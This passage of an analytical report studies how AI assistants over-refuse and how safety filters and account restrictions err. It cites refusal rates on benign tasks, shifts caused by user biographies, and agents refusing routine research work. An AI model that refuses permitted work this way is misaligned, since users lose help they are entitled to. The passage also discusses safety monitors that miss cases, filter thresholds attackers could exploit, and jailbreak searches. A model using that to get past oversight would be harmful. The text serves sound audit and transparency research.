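In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas. They tested 15 personas on 16 open-weight models, using three tasks and nine prompt wordings. Refusal rates varied greatly by model and task. When asked to judge how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 0.1%. False refusals almost disappeared in the newest Llama and Qwen models but rose in Gemma 2. The prompts assigned the persona to the model, which may not have the same effect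 as a user describing herself.

A user's biography can change how often a model refuses tasks, even when it contains nothing sensitive. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, put a few lines about an ordinary office job and hobbies before each of 176 tasks for AI agents. On the benign versions of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's refusals rose from 27.8% to 38.1%. Adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition" raised them to 46.0%, so more than half of the total increase came from the neutral biography. Across models, the extra effect of the disclosure was usually modest and not always statistically significant.

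*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on completing text from Wikipedia. The model failed 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was a Black man than when he said he was a white man. Hardly any of the failures were safety refusals. Of the 1,743 failures across all conditions, only 38 were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt.

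The model evaded 630 times when the biography stated a Black identity, and 848 times in total when it stated a white or Singaporean one. Without a biography, the model evaded 116 times when the instruction was in African American English and 95 times when it was in standard English. The presence of a biography seems to have mattered much more than the dialect. The other model in the study, Qwen3-VL-8B, never refused.

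A matched test of stated identity needs two controls, one with no biography and one with a neutral biography of the same length. It should also measure whether stating an identity makes the model comply with more harmful requests, since *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that truthful personal details can distort a model's safety behaviour.

### Comparing occupations, languages and groups

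A person's work may affect refusals more than her identity does. In the competition data, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and none about reading logs. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on 107 life science tasks. The agents refused from 7% to 74% of routine research tasks, depending on the model and software, and those that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more of the dangerous ones. An auditor who compares biologists with programmers should therefore use the same model and software for both.

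To compare languages, an audit should measure how much a flagged history raises the refusal rate in each one, because a filter may work worse in one language for everybody. Suppose an assistant refuses 2% of English test requests from an account with a clean history and 4% from an account with a flagged one, while in Portuguese it refuses 4% and 14%. The flagged history adds two percentage points in English and ten in Portuguese, so it harms Portuguese speakers more. Fluent speakers should check that the translated requests are as ambiguous as the originals. None of the studies described here makes this comparison.

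An auditor inside the company can compare error rates and restriction times by language or country. She should sample small groups separately and weight the results. If speakers of one language hold 2% of restricted accounts, a single random sample of 385 will include only about eight of them. Providers may not know users' ethnicity or occupation, and guessing these from their conversations would create another sensitive record. A voluntary survey would be less intrusive, though the people who answer may not be typical.

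### Which figures a provider could publish

Providers have good reason to hide their thresholds from attackers, but not their error rates. OpenAI has already disclosed that its GPT-5.6 monitor missed roughly one in five of a difficult set of cyber cases. Publishing the share of restricted users who are harmless would help attackers much less than that disclosure.

OpenAI also publishes one measure of mistaken refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided them on 98.9% of a set of benign biology prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. This measure covers only the model's own refusals, but publishing a similar figure for monitors and account restrictions would be no more dangerous. A company may prefer to keep a bad error rate private to avoid embarrassment, but that is not a security reason.

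| Figure | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of restricted accounts judged harmless, with its margin of error | Everyone | It doesn't show how to avoid a flag |
| Share of flags from the strict filter alone or from retries | Everyone | It describes the system's errors, not its limits |
| Time under restriction, in broad bands and after a delay | Everyone | Exact times could reveal the clearing rule |
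| Error rates by language and broad occupation | Everyone, if the groups are large | Small groups could expose individuals, and narrow topics could expose gaps |
| Thresholds, counting periods and weights | Auditors only | Attackers could stay just below the limit |
| Flagged requests and their scores | Auditors only | They would expose users and help attackers test disguises |

Keeping thresholds secret probably delays attackers more than it stops them, since they can experiment with disposable accounts. Honest researchers would find the same thresholds by running matched accounts. They should publish the size of the effect and give the exact trigger only to the provider.

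The reports that European law already requires are a poor substitute for these figures. Anthropic says the format of the official templates is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai", and its report covers only part of the service.

### Privacy, cost and who could run the audit

The provider can compare the two filters on its own computers and release only the counts, so nobody has to read the requests. The blind review is more intrusive. If 60% of the 770 restricted accounts are harmless, reviewers will have read the private conversations of about 460 people who did nothing wrong. Asking for permission first would protect them, but misusers would be more likely to refuse, which would make the restricted group look more innocent than it is. A better compromise is to remove names, show reviewers a limited sample of each user's messages, and keep the text on the provider's systems.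 The 385 unrestricted accounts can come from volunteers, because their only purpose is to disguise which accounts are restricted.

If two people each spend an hour on each of the 1,155 accounts, the review takes 2,310 hours and, at $75 an hour, costs about $173,000. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for general-purpose jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Even at $1 per GPU hour, that search would have cost four times as much as the review.

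The provider's own staff could do most of the work cheaply, but the team that sets the thresholds should not judge the results. Outside testers have already had much of the access an auditor would need. Before GPT-5.6's release, OpenAI let four private organisations and the UK AI Security Institute see its classifiers' labels in real time and read its safety monitor's reasoning. The institute also saw the exact wording of the policies. An auditor would also need each account's status and history. Those testers were looking for harmful requests that got through, so an auditor would need a mandate to look for harmless users who were stopped as well.

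University researchers are better placed than the provider to run the matched accounts, because a provider that knew which accounts were tests could treat them differently. The provider could still agree in advance not to penalise researchers who follow published rules, and check afterwards which accounts belonged to them. European data protection authorities could examine the records without the provider's consent, though they would probably need outside technical help to rerun the filters.
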